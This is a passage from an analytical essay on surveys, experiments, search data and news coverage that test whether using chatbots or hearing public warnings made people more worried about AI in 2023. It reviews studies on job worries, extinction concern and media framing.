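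Li and colleagues surveyed 960 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. People who used generative AI more had better opinions of it, and most non-users had a negative opinion. But only 6.5%, about 62 people, were non-users. People who earn money from online studies and still avoid generative AI in 2026 may well have strong objections to it. Participants generally knew about faults that appear in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often didn't know about problems in how it was developed, such as how developers collect data. This is roughly what one would expect if using a chatbot teaches people about the faults they can see.

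Professional AI researchers have more first-hand knowledge of the technology than ordinary users. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*) asked 582 researchers and 825 American adults the same questions about AI systems that could feel or perceive things. The two groups made similar forecasts of when such systems would exist, but 59% of the public and 46% of researchers thought these systems would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without feelings. Two-thirds of the public wanted governments to regulate them immediately, compared with 41% of researchers. Selection may again explain these differences, because people who think AI is dangerous may avoid making a career of it.

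The same survey casts further doubt on the answers weekly users gave in April 2023, when about two-thirds of them told Morning Consult that existing AI tools were capable of sentience. A year later, the median member of the public put the chance that any AI system already had subjective experience at 5%, and the median researcher put it at 1%. Being capable of sentience is a looser claim than having it, but the difference is still large. Either many early weekly users had a very unusual view of the technology, or many agreed with whatever the questionnaire suggested.

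Groups that used chatbots more were more worried when compared by age, but less worried when compared by income. Gottfried and colleagues found in February 2026 that 66% of Americans under 30 used chatbots and 48% expected AI to affect society negatively, the highest shares of any age group. Among people aged 65 and over, 23% used chatbots and 35% expected a negative effect. People with higher incomes used chatbots more than people with lower incomes (66% to 41%) but were less likely to expect a negative effect (33% to 40%). If use had a strong effect, it would have to work in opposite directions by age and by income, so other differences between these groups probably matter more.

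### Why later users looked calmer

The change in direction is smaller than it first seems because, among people with an opinion, weekly users in April 2023 were hardly more worried than non-users on most questions. The later change was mainly from almost no gap to users being less worried than non-users. The users, the tools and the questions had all changed by then.

The makeup of chatbot users changed a lot. Weekly users in 2023 were mostly men, and nearly all of them had heard of AGI. By 2026, about half of American adults used chatbots, and women were almost as likely as men to use them (47% versus 50%), according to Gottfried and colleagues.

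The makeup of the non-user group also changed, which may matter more. In early 2023, many people had not used a chatbot because they had not got round to it or did not know chatbots existed. By 2026, nearly everyone had heard of them, and non-users had more often chosen not to use one. Six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, followed by worries about privacy and accuracy. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year. As curious and untroubled people took up chatbots, the remaining non-users would have become more worried on average, even if nobody had changed their mind.

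Better tools could also have made users calmer, since a chatbot that does useful work every day may come to feel ordinary. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) offers a little evidence. It surveyed the same 114 people three times over more than a year, which avoids the problem of comparing different kinds of people. Their self-rated dependence on AI increased. Their negative attitudes first rose slightly, from 3.45 to 3.54, and then fell to 3.17. But their positive attitudes also fell, from 3.84 to 3.65, so they seem to have lost interest in the subject more than they gained confidence in AI. The group was small and there were no non-users for comparison, so anything else that happened during the study could explain the change.

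If first-hand use drove the alarm, users should have grown more worried as the tools improved, unless only the first encounter with a chatbot frightens people. A first-encounter effect would fit the later surveys, but it doesn't explain April 2023. Users' first encounters were recent then, yet those with an opinion were about as worried about an existential threat as non-users.

The largest part of the difference probably comes from the questions. Gallup's respondents had to choose between improvement and harm, and couldn't say that they expected both. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent American surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when one is available, as 37% did in Pew's. Negative views still outnumbered positive ones in all five, so wording affects the size of each group but doesn't reverse the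 balance.

Users can also worry about their own use of chatbots, which non-users can't. In May 2026, Elon University asked chatbot users about their habits. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 51% felt lazy or thought they were taking shortcuts at least some of the time, 39% thought they were becoming too dependent on chatbots for answers, and 22% had felt manipulated. Most also described good experiences, such as learning new things. So a user could sincerely choose Gallup's optimistic statement and still be uneasy about how chatbots were affecting her.

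The later comparisons of users and non-users mainly cover trust, benefits and effects on society, with little about extinction. Still, most users appear to be concerned about it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans in September 2026 were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Rainie and Anderson found that 65% of adults had used a chatbot or similar program in the past week. If both figures are right, at least 58% of weekly users must have been concerned, even if every non-user was.

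## Experiments with hands-on use and with warnings

Experiments can avoid the selection effects that distort comparisons like Morning Consult's. When researchers choose at random who uses ChatGPT, users and non-users differ beforehand only by chance. Two teams ran such experiments in 2023, one mostly before the prominent warnings and one after them, and their results point in different directions.

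### Writing tasks in early 2023

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 453 college-educated American professionals between 27 January and 21 February 2023. They were marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources staff and managers. Each completed two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes that resembled their normal work, such as a press release or a delicate email, with bonus pay for good writing. Between the tasks, half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second task. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups made a similar effort to sign up.

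In the ChatGPT group, 80% chose to use the program. The group spent about 17 minutes on the second task, compared with 27 in the other group, and got better marks from graders who didn't know which texts had been written with ChatGPT's help. Most users handed in the chatbot's text with few or no changes. If seeing a machine do one's own job is frightening, the experiment should have frightened these people.

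The ChatGPT group became more worried about AI replacing workers in their occupation. Their worry was 0.27 standard deviations higher than the other group's, which means that the average person in the ChatGPT group was more worried than about 61% of the people in the other group. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread.) But they also became more hopeful. Their expectation that AI would make workers in their occupation more productive was 0.38 standard deviations higher, and their optimism about future advances in AI was 0.21 higher.

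These figures understate the effect of use, because a fifth of the ChatGPT group didn't use the program and 10% to 20% of the other group did. For people whose use depended on which group they were in, the effect on worry was probably about 0.4 standard deviations.

This is the best experimental evidence for the first-hand explanation, since most of the experiment took place before Roose's column and all of it before the open letters. If worry follows a bell curve, an effect of this size, 0.4 standard deviations, would take a group from 38% concerned to about 54%. A rise that large among the 18% of Americans who had used ChatGPT by July 2023 would account for about 3 of the 14 points by which concern about AI in daily life rose. Even this estimate is high, because Pew asked whether people were more concerned than excited, and in the experiment hope rose more than worry did.

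The difference had also disappeared when Noy and Zhang questioned the same people two weeks later, and again after two months: the groups no longer differed in worry or optimism. They interpret the original difference as a short-lived reaction to a first encounter with ChatGPT, which 68% of the participants were having. In a note they add that the group without ChatGPT may instead have caught up as awareness of the program spread, which would mean that worry grew in that group rather than fading in the other.

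The other group catching up is a good explanation for the two-month result, because those interviews took place between late March and late April, after GPT-4 and the pause letter had given everyone new reasons to worry. It explains the two-week result less well. Those interviews ended in the first week of March, before either event, so the other group would have had to gain as much worry in two weeks without a demonstration as the ChatGPT group had gained from one. Fading worry in the ChatGPT group seems the likelier cause of most of the change.

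The extra worry disappeared even though people kept using ChatGPT. After two weeks, 34% of the ChatGPT group had used it at work in the past week, compared with 18% of the other group. After two months, the figures were 42% and 27%.

### Office tasks in July 2023

For *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) ran their experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults from 19 to 28 July 2023, after both open letters had appeared. They asked 504 participants to use ChatGPT for three tasks and the other 537 to do the tasks without it. The tasks were to improve a rude and badly spelled email, judge which of two texts about a universal basic income was more persuasive, and answer questions about a difficult passage from a law school admission test. The whole survey took about half an hour, and the questions about AI came right after the tasks.

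The researchers had registered in advance their predictions that users would be more afraid of losing their jobs and more negative about AI, but the results supported neither prediction.

| Statement | Agreed or thought it likely, without ChatGPT | Change in the ChatGPT group, in points |
|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | −10.2 |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | −8.3 |
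| AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | +7.5 |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | +8.8 |
| AI or another machine will replace my job within five years | 19.1% | −2.7 |
| I will lose my job because I lack technological skill | 9.2% | +0.2 |

The two small changes about jobs could easily be due to chance. The change about humanity is very unlikely to be, and is between about 4 and 16 points after allowing for sampling error. Men's and women's answers changed by nearly the same amount. If the British result held for the 18% of Americans who had used ChatGPT by then, their use would have lowered the share of all Americans who saw a serious threat to humanity by about 2 points.

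The first-hand explanation predicts the opposite. Its defenders could point out that all the participants already had ChatGPT accounts. Haslberger and colleagues couldn't build the chatbot into their questionnaire, so they needed people who could open it themselves. To find them, the polling company YouGov surveyed 34,211 people in April and early May. About 16% had an account, and 18% had used ChatGPT at all, some of them through someone else's account.

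The experiment therefore measured how another half hour with ChatGPT affected people who had mostly used it before. If their first use had alarmed them, it would have alarmed both groups, so comparing the groups can't reveal that effect. The researchers argue that this makes their estimates conservative, because newcomers would have reacted more strongly. That is right only if newcomers react in the same direction, and Noy and Zhang's participants, most of them newcomers, became more worried about jobs as well as more hopeful.

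This defence of the first-hand explanation has limits, because only 30% of the British participants used ChatGPT every week, and 23% said they never used it despite having an account. When Haslberger and colleagues left out the frequent users, the results were much the same. So if a first encounter with ChatGPT was frightening, half an hour of using it for office work was enough to reduce the fear in people who barely knew the program. Two-thirds of the account holders were men and nearly 80% had degrees, so they didn't represent Britain well, but they were a reasonable sample of the people whom the first-hand explanation is about.

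The ChatGPT group may have become calmer because using the tool showed them that it was less powerful than its reputation suggested. At the end of the survey, participants wrote a few lines about what mattered most in dealing with AI's effects on work. The researchers removed 38 answers that ChatGPT had probably written, then sorted the rest by theme with a statistical program. The ChatGPT group wrote slightly more about the limits of current AI and slightly less about job losses, which fits this explanation, but each difference was under 1.5 percentage points. Another possible explanation is that participants were in a good mood after getting help with a tedious test. Most users rated ChatGPT as useful, and Noy and Zhang's participants enjoyed their writing much more with it than without it. A good mood would not have lasted, but nobody surveyed the British participants again to see whether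 they stayed calmer.

Haslberger and colleagues asked people about their own jobs, while the American professionals had answered about everyone in their occupation. The British users were no more afraid for themselves, but their support for government training for anyone who wants better skills was about 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale. The researchers conclude that using ChatGPT made people think of others who might lose out. If so, some worry about jobs in general could have risen in July too, without showing up in people's answers about their own prospects.

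### Longer and more open-ended chats

Office tasks are a narrow sample of what people did with chatbots in 2023. Roose, for example, was not using Bing for office work. People who asked ChatGPT about itself, or tried to make it misbehave, may have formed a very different impression.

The little experimental evidence on freer use suggests that it, too, makes people like AI more. In *Use matters*, Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski (2025) brought people into a laboratory for three 20-minute sessions with ChatGPT. Use raised their acceptance of AI, especially when they explored the program with some guidance instead of using it for a task. Exploration also encouraged what the researchers call solutionism, the belief that technology can solve all major problems, and uncritical beliefs about what AI would be able to do in future.

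Clara's astonishing evening made her think very capable AI was nearer, and her worry rose because she already believed that such AI would be dangerous. Flaßhoff and colleagues' participants seem to have raised their expectations of the technology and welcomed it at the same time, so people can be strongly impressed by what AI can do without being alarmed.

Weeks of personal conversation with a chatbot may change people's views of it even more. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) compares people who actively used a chatbot for social and emotional purposes with people who kept to a baseline level of use. Attachment to the AI grew by 33 percentage points more in the active group, and the belief that it showed empathy grew by 26 points more. The active users also became more satisfied with the chatbot, although someone who credits a chatbot with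 feelings could come to fear it.

Neither study rules out that a few chats were frightening. Suppose one user in a hundred went from unworried to very worried because of a conversation. In a group of 504, that would raise the share of worried people by one percentage point, too little to detect with a margin of error of about six points. But roughly 36 million Americans had tried ChatGPT by March 2023, and one in a hundred of them is about 360,000 people. Their screenshots could have alarmed many others, as second-hand evidence, while the average user grew calmer.

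### Danes who gave their views before ChatGPT existed

Danish researchers asked people in the spring of 2022, some months before ChatGPT came out, whether the benefits of AI in health care outweigh the risks. In 2024 they asked 5,899 of them again, and also asked whether they had used ChatGPT. About half of the participants had diabetes, because the panel came from a diabetes study, and most were in their sixties.

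Only 20% of the Danish respondents had tried ChatGPT by 2024. In 2022, 62% of these future users thought that the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 35% of those who never tried it. This 27-point gap existed before any of them had used ChatGPT, so all of it is a selection effect. Much of it arose because future non-users were more often unsure (43% compared with 19%). Among people who had an opinion, 76% of future users and 61% of future non-users saw mainly benefits. Gallup's 36-point gap between daily users and non-users in 2025 came from another country and a different question, but the Danish figures show how large such a gap can be before anyone uses a chatbot.

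ChatGPT use was also associated with changes in opinion. Among people who were unsure in 2022, 29% of those who then tried ChatGPT saw mainly benefits by 2024, compared with 14% of those who did not try it. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and diabetes. Among people who began with a positive or negative view, users were less likely than non-users to become unsure, but use did not clearly push them towards either view. Before the researchers weighted the sample to resemble the wider population, unsure people who tried ChatGPT were more likely than unsure non-users to have moved to the negative view as well as to the positive one.

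This resembles the Morning Consult poll, in which weekly users differed mainly in being more likely to have an opinion. Trying a chatbot seems to help people make up their minds, and in health care they seem to decide in AI's favour more often. This evidence is weaker than an experiment's because people chose whether to try ChatGPT. An unsure person who was becoming interested in AI might have been more likely both to try it and to think well of it.

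Meanwhile the panel as a whole became more negative about AI. The share who thought the risks outweighed the benefits doubled from 3.3% to 6.7%, and the share who saw mainly benefits fell from 40% to 35%. The shift was smaller among users than among non-users. As with Americans over 65, people who had never used ChatGPT were becoming more negative, so something else must have influenced them.

### Headlines, articles and a public talk

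If other people's warnings drove the alarm, giving people warnings should make them more worried. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only their content would differ.

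In the first experiment, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such catastrophes by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The third experiment found a similar increase of 0.25 points on the same scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, the increase in the third experiment was 0.31 points, about half as large in proportion to the scale, and it was no longer statistically reliable after the researchers corrected for the 69 hypotheses they tested across the three experiments.

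The effect is therefore probably real, but small. People who had just read five headlines about catastrophe still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms, including misinformation and job losses, than catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi ran the experiments mainly to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from those present harms, and they found no consistent sign that it does. Readers may also become more convinced that AI could cause a disaster without becoming more worried about it.

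By 2024, the control group had also lived through more than a year of such headlines. The experiments measured the effect of five more, just as the British experiment measured the effect of another half hour with ChatGPT. All of them probably missed the effect of a first exposure.

Reading longer texts can have a clearer effect. In early 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues ran an experiment in which they gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about the dangers of AI, including a 2023 article about Hinton's departure from Google (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading, and the analysis included only those who passed a test on the articles.

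Participants' view of AI's overall effect on society became more negative. The Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio for a whole set of data, was about 147,000 to 1 in favour of a real change. This is overwhelming evidence that opinions changed, but it doesn't measure the size of the change. Participants also had less faith that testing could make AI safe, but this result is weaker than it looks. The researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, so the second set may simply have drawn more sceptical answers.

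The articles lowered readers' general opinion of AI but hardly changed their expectations about AI replacing workers. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they increased fear of humans losing control of AI, the danger that Hinton and others had warned about. With 97 readers, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on that fear.

The other 718 participants read neutral descriptions of AI, some in human terms, such as how a model "thinks", and others in technical terms. The wording made little or no difference to their opinions. This weakens the argument that sensational wording by itself turned the public against AI, at least for this kind of wording and a single reading. The content of the articles seems to matter more.

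Warnings about nearer problems may also work better than warnings about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health raise concern more than extinction does. Campaign groups, which have good reason to find out which messages mobilise the public, tested the messages on 1,063 people. The result suggests that the extinction statement, the most extreme warning of 2023, was not the most effective kind of warning.

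Hearing a full argument, with time for questions, changed some people's estimates of extinction risk itself. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers 89 people gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Individual estimates rose for 29 people, fell for 6 and stayed in the same range for 54.

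| Had heard or read about the arguments | People | Estimate went up | Estimate went down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The study had no control group, one of the two researchers was the speaker, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed with the wording of the extinction statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a YouGov poll in July 2023. About half of the roughly 180 people present are missing from the comparison. Some people may have raised their estimates out of politeness, though the poll was anonymous.

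The results by familiarity are more informative than the average. The groups began with similar estimates, and the people who knew least changed theirs most. General politeness would not obviously explain that difference. An argument has the most effect on someone who hasn't heard it before, and in the spring of 2023 most of the public hadn't heard these arguments. Warnings may therefore have had a larger effect then than the experiments of 2024 found. The ten self-described experts are too few to support any conclusion about experts.

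### Experience and information in the same experiment

An experiment in February 2023 tested the effects of both experience with AI and information about it on the same people. Researchers hired American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid jobs, and 1,502 of them completed all the surveys. Only 15% were familiar with ChatGPT.

After a first survey, the researchers randomly assigned the workers to a task described as either dull and paying $1 or more interesting and paying $3. The two tasks were the same. The researchers told some workers that an algorithm had made the assignment and others that a member of staff had. Everyone also rated the tone of eight comments by experts. Some workers read comments that nearly all described benefits of AI, others read comments that nearly all described its harms, and the rest read about fashion. Four to seven days later, under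 the name of a different employer, the researchers asked the workers whether governments should use algorithms in place of officials to decide matters such as police patrols, parole and food assistance.

Having an algorithm assign their task had no detectable effect on workers' views on these government policies, whether it gave them the good job or the bad one. But they were less satisfied with their task and put in less effort when an algorithm had chosen it, and some complained bitterly about its judgement.

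The comments changed the workers' views. Workers who had read about the benefits of AI were 12 points more likely than those who had read about fashion to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and workers who had read about harms were 8 points less likely. Views moved toward the comments even among workers who had started with the opposite opinion. The average change was small, however, and there was almost none for decisions such as parole, where people strongly preferred a human. Hopeful comments also had more effect than worrying ones, so the experiment is awkward to cite as an explanation of alarm.

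The comparison was uneven, which may explain why information appeared to have a clearer effect than experience. A worker who gets a task from an algorithm learns almost nothing about what AI can do, and these workers could learn nothing because no algorithm had judged them. The comments dealt with accuracy and bias, which bear directly on whether a government should rely on AI. A fair test would give both groups the same facts, as Simonsohn and colleagues did in their games, where people gave more weight to what had happened in their own group. The Mechanical Turk result shows that people don't generalise from every encounter with AI, but it is weak evidence about the effect of an evening with ChatGPT, which could teach a user a good deal.

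### Why a response to a warning need not be herding

This evidence doesn't yet show that people followed one another. Someone who became more worried after reading about Hinton's departure from Google may have found one of his reasons convincing or may have deferred to him because of his standing, but would answer a questionnaire the same way in either case.

The experiments contain some hints that people were weighing reasons. Mechanical Turk workers who had read about harms most often said they were persuaded most by the comments about racial discrimination and about judging individuals by data on groups. Those who had read about benefits most often chose the comments about accuracy and safety at work. Comments about human judges getting tired or moody persuaded few. People who merely absorbed the mood of what they read would have had less reason to be selective. Cheerful comments about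 fashion also did not change the workers' opinion of AI, and comments about AI did not change their opinion of gun laws. But the comments came from experts, so trust in experts may have contributed too.

Hoes and Gilardi varied what the headlines were about but not who gave the warning, so their results can't show whether a famous name adds to a warning's effect. Soares's audience and the people who read about Hinton got a name and an argument together. Researchers could separate the two by showing people the one-sentence extinction statement, with the signatures for half of them and without for the rest. Any extra worry among those who saw the signatures would come from deference to the signatories.

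Deference to the names is not enough to establish an informational cascade, in which people follow others regardless of their own evidence. To detect one, researchers would also have to ask participants beforehand what they had seen chatbots do, then check whether those experiences still affected how worried they were after seeing the names. None of these experiments did this, and the laboratory games that made a similar check used coloured balls as the evidence.

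### How far the results apply to 2023

The experiments on use leave out GPT-4, the most striking new evidence of the spring. Noy and Zhang finished their experiment before its release. In July, the free version of ChatGPT still ran on GPT-3.5, and only about one in six of the account holders YouGov had found was paying for a better version. Nobody randomly assigned people to compare the two models. A programmer who watched GPT-4 fix GPT-3.5's mistakes might have become more worried than anyone in these experiments.

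The experiments also provide more evidence about jobs than about extinction. Worry about jobs rose after use in the winter but not in the summer, and the differences in questions, participants and date are large enough to account for that. Only the British experiment measured views on danger to humanity, and agreement that AI is "a serious threat to humanity" fell by 10 points after use. That phrase could mean many things short of extinction, but it is hard to see how use could have lowered agreement with it and still been the main source of fear about extinction. For use to explain that fear, first encounters, or GPT-4, would need to have had the opposite effect from the one measured.

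Warnings can reach people who never use a chatbot. Answers on a five-point scale typically have a standard deviation of about one point, so the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines was roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, smaller than the effect of ChatGPT on worry about jobs. If the same shift applied to concern about AI in daily life, the share of a group who were concerned would rise from 38% to about 48%. If half of American adults had seen such headlines, concern would have risen by 5 points nationally, compared with 3 points from the larger effect on the 18% who had used ChatGPT. The figure of one half is a guess, but the headlines would still have had the larger national effect if the true share were well below half.

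Neither effect is known to last. The workers on Mechanical Turk still held their changed views after four to seven days, while the worry among Noy and Zhang's professionals had disappeared within two weeks. The researchers who tested the headlines, the articles and the Harvard talk did not question people again. Concern about AI in daily life, however, has stayed near 52% in the United States since August 2023. A reaction that fades in days could keep concern at that level only if something, such as steady news coverage, kept renewing it.

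## Search and news records

Pew's yearly polls can't show in which month of 2023 the alarm began, but searches and news articles have dates. In principle, these records could show whether worry rose as people started using ChatGPT or jumped after the open letters, and how much alarming news there was.

### What Google Trends measures

Google Trends shows how search interest in a word or topic changes over time, but not the number of searches. Google takes a sample of searches and works out what share of them were for the term in a given place and period. The Google News Initiative, the company's programme for journalists, explains that Google then puts these shares on a scale from 0 to 100 by dividing each point on the graph by the highest one, which becomes 100.

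A steep search curve for a phrase such as "AI extinction" may represent very few people. Suppose "ChatGPT" makes up 2,000 of every million searches in its peak week, and "AI extinction" makes up 2 of every million in its peak week. Both peaks appear as 100 on separate graphs, but "AI extinction" would be a flat line at zero on a shared graph.

Google also removes repeated searches by the same person within a short time, shows very rare terms as zero, and adds small random fluctuations to protect privacy. For rarely searched terms, these fluctuations can look like spikes of interest. Google warns that Trends is not a scientific poll, and that a spike shows only that many people seem to be searching for something, for some unspecified reason.

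Many people who type "ChatGPT" into Google want to open the chatbot. *Strong Regularities in Growth and Decline of Popularity of Social Media Services* (2014) cites a study in which over 25% of searches were for names such as Facebook or YouTube, typed by people who wanted to open those sites. Searches for "ChatGPT" are therefore a measure of use, but only a rough one, because regular users may have bookmarked the site and some searchers just wanted to know what the name meant. About half of the voters in a Fox News poll in April 2023 were not very or not at all familiar with programs like ChatGPT, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

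People who search for "AI risk" or "AI extinction" may be looking up someone else's worry rather than their own. The searcher could be a user frightened by a chat, a reader who has just seen the extinction statement, or a student writing an essay. Google Trends doesn't distinguish between them or show what they believed after reading the results. It also misses anyone whose chats were so convincing that they saw no need to search.

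### Searches before the open letters

In *How popular is ChatGPT?*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Stewart (2023) compared searches for several AI terms with searches for more familiar things. The terms included "AI alignment", the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The comparison came out on 23 February, before GPT-4 and both open letters.

| Topic | Searches in | Change | Familiar comparison |
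|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | United States | New since November 2022 | More than Taylor Swift or Drake, about a third of the word game Wordle |
| OpenAI | United States | About 15 times as many since ChatGPT came out | From usually below Blockbuster Video, a defunct rental chain, to about level with Samsung |
| AI | World | Roughly tripled in under a year | From about level with dinosaurs to about level with birds |
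| AI alignment | World | Roughly quadrupled in two years | About level with colonising the moon, possibly higher |

Wordle had fallen to about a third of its spring 2022 popularity, so ChatGPT was getting roughly a ninth as many searches as Wordle had at that earlier point. That is still a lot for a product less than three months old. The tripling of searches for AI can't all be due to ChatGPT, because Stewart measured it from the 2022 trial release of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator.

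Interest in alignment was at a record level but still low, and Stewart couldn't tell from the graph whether ChatGPT had affected it. Twelve weeks of heavy use had made ChatGPT and its maker famous, but there was no obvious rush to read about the danger of losing control of AI. This is evidence against the idea that first encounters with ChatGPT made people fear that danger, but it is weak because "alignment" is a specialist's word. A frightened user would more probably have typed "will AI take over", and a user worried about her job would have searched for something else.

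### Searches about AI risk in the spring of 2023

Searches about existential risk from AI rose quickly in the spring of 2023 and later fell, while the number of people who had tried ChatGPT kept growing. The searches therefore followed the events of that spring more closely than they followed the use of ChatGPT.

The events came too close together to separate their effects, so that pattern does not clearly favour the herding account. GPT-4, the pause letter and Yudkowsky's call in *Time* for a shutdown of AI development all appeared within about two weeks in March. A rise in late March could mean that GPT-4 had alarmed its users, that the letter had alarmed its readers, or both. One could also have led to the other. A programmer whom GPT-4 had unsettled on 15 March might have looked up the risks only after learning a name for them from the letter, and a reader of the letter might have tried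 a chatbot out of curiosity.

The later fall in searches is also hard to interpret. People who have looked up a worry once don't need to look it up every week, and concern about AI in daily life stayed near 52% in the United States long after searches had fallen.

In *Coupled-NeuralHP*, Rafe and Das (2026) looked for months in 2022 when the relationship between AI patents and American searches about AI seemed to change abruptly. Four of the months contained well-known events, including ChatGPT's launch, and the other eight served as a comparison. The strongest apparent break fell in February, a comparison month, and the month of ChatGPT's launch ranked 11th out of 12. This is a reason for caution when matching curves to dates, because a method can find turning points where nothing in particular happened. The result doesn't show that the launch had no effect, since interest in AI plainly grew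 after it.

Countries where people could read about the pause letter but couldn't open ChatGPT would make a better test. If searches about AI risk had risen just as much there, people's own use could not explain that rise.

### Numbers that look stronger than they are

*"Is ChatGPT Safe?" Google searches up 614%* (London Loves Business, 30 March 2023) reported that searches for that question had soared since 16 March because people were worried about AI's impact on their future. The figure came from Cryptomaniaks, a cryptocurrency education website that gained publicity by supplying it. Neither the website nor the article gave the level of searches before the rise.

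The 614% figure probably reflects an increase from 14 to 100 on Google's scale. The percentage would be the same whether the number of searches rose from 14 to 100 or from 14,000 to 100,000. The fortnight began two days after GPT-4's release and included the publication of the pause letter, so either people's own use of ChatGPT or other people's warnings could explain even a very large rise.

The question is also ambiguous. People might naturally ask "Is ChatGPT safe?" before opening an account, and they may only want to know what happens to their personal details. If twice as many people are about to try ChatGPT, twice as many will ask this, even if they are no more worried than earlier newcomers were.

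A later jump in searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" was odder. Searches rose sharply on 5 June, stayed high until 1 August, and fell the next day to their earlier path of steady growth. One suggested cause was an official consultation, but that lasted six weeks and the jump lasted more than eight. Public worry doesn't usually start and stop on particular days. Automated searches might, and Google acknowledges that it sometimes leaves these in the data. A change in how Google counted searches could also produce this pattern. Nobody seems to have established the cause, but someone who found a prominent warning from early June could easily have credited it with the jump.

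Rafe and Das combined American searches for 20 terms into one index and compared it with the share of people who told Pew in polls that they had heard a lot about AI. The correlation was 0.57, but it rests on only three points in time. With three unrelated points, chance alone would produce a positive correlation at least that strong about three times in ten. The poll question asked about awareness, and none of the 20 search terms mentioned extinction, though they included "AI ethics", "AI bias" and "deepfake". Rafe and Das say that Google Trends captures attention, not attitudes.

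### How much news there was

News archives also show only what was published, not what readers believed. For *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges*, Karanouh (2023) collected headlines about AI and ChatGPT from 100 popular English-language news sources, most of them American or European. There were 748 in December 2022 and 2,716 in February 2023, a fourfold rise in headlines per day before either open letter was published.

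Roe and Perkins (2023), in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, counted 671 headlines in the British press between January and May. The monthly totals were 38, 133, 127, 178 and 195. The largest rise came in February, when Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot and Roose wrote his column about it. A smaller rise followed the pause letter.

The volume of news has the same problem as the searches. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* reports that the number of articles over time followed the same pattern as Google searches, with a clear increase around ChatGPT's launch. Product launches gave journalists something to write about and the public something new to try, so readers could have been following journalists, or both could have been reacting to ChatGPT itself.

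### How alarming the news was

Measurements of tone disagree widely. A program Karanouh used to score nearly 8,000 of the headlines rated 43% as positive, 38% as neutral and 19% as negative. "Stock" appeared 396 times and "job" 172 times, so someone reading these headlines would have seen more about investments than about unemployment. But the program was poor at detecting bad news. It rated a headline about a chatbot "that could take your job" as positive. When Karanouh reread the headlines about jobs, nearly twice as many seemed negative as the program had counted. If the program missed half of all negative headlines, their true share was about 38%.

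Roe and Perkins read and sorted their headlines themselves, and put 37% under "impending danger", the largest group. Another 26% explained what the technology was, 13% described benefits, and 11% described harm or failures that ChatGPT and similar programs had already caused. The British figures look much gloomier than Karanouh's, but they also cover April and May, when the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google were in the news.

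Only 28 of the British headlines, or 4%, were about someone testing a chatbot, such as a journalist who used ChatGPT as a secretary for a week. Headlines about impending danger were almost nine times as common. At most 29% of the headlines, including those about benefits and failures, offered second-hand evidence of what AI could do, and some of these were predictions. Articles usually contain more facts than their headlines, but people who only skimmed the headlines would have seen more warnings than demonstrations.

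*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* compares news coverage in the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after, using 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites. The study used a program to label sentences about AI with "frames", the kinds of situation that words bring to mind. For example, "warned" evokes the Warning frame. Danger frames grew from 1.76% to 2.19% of all frames, and the Warning frame became up to three times as common. The share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

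These changes in proportion are modest, but the average number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842. About 50 articles a month contained a danger frame before ChatGPT, and about 377 did afterwards. If the proportion had stayed at 37.7%, there would still have been about 317. More than four-fifths of the increase in articles with a danger frame therefore came from the growth in AI news. People who read whatever appeared on the front page would have seen far more talk of danger, even though the average article about AI was only slightly darker in tone.

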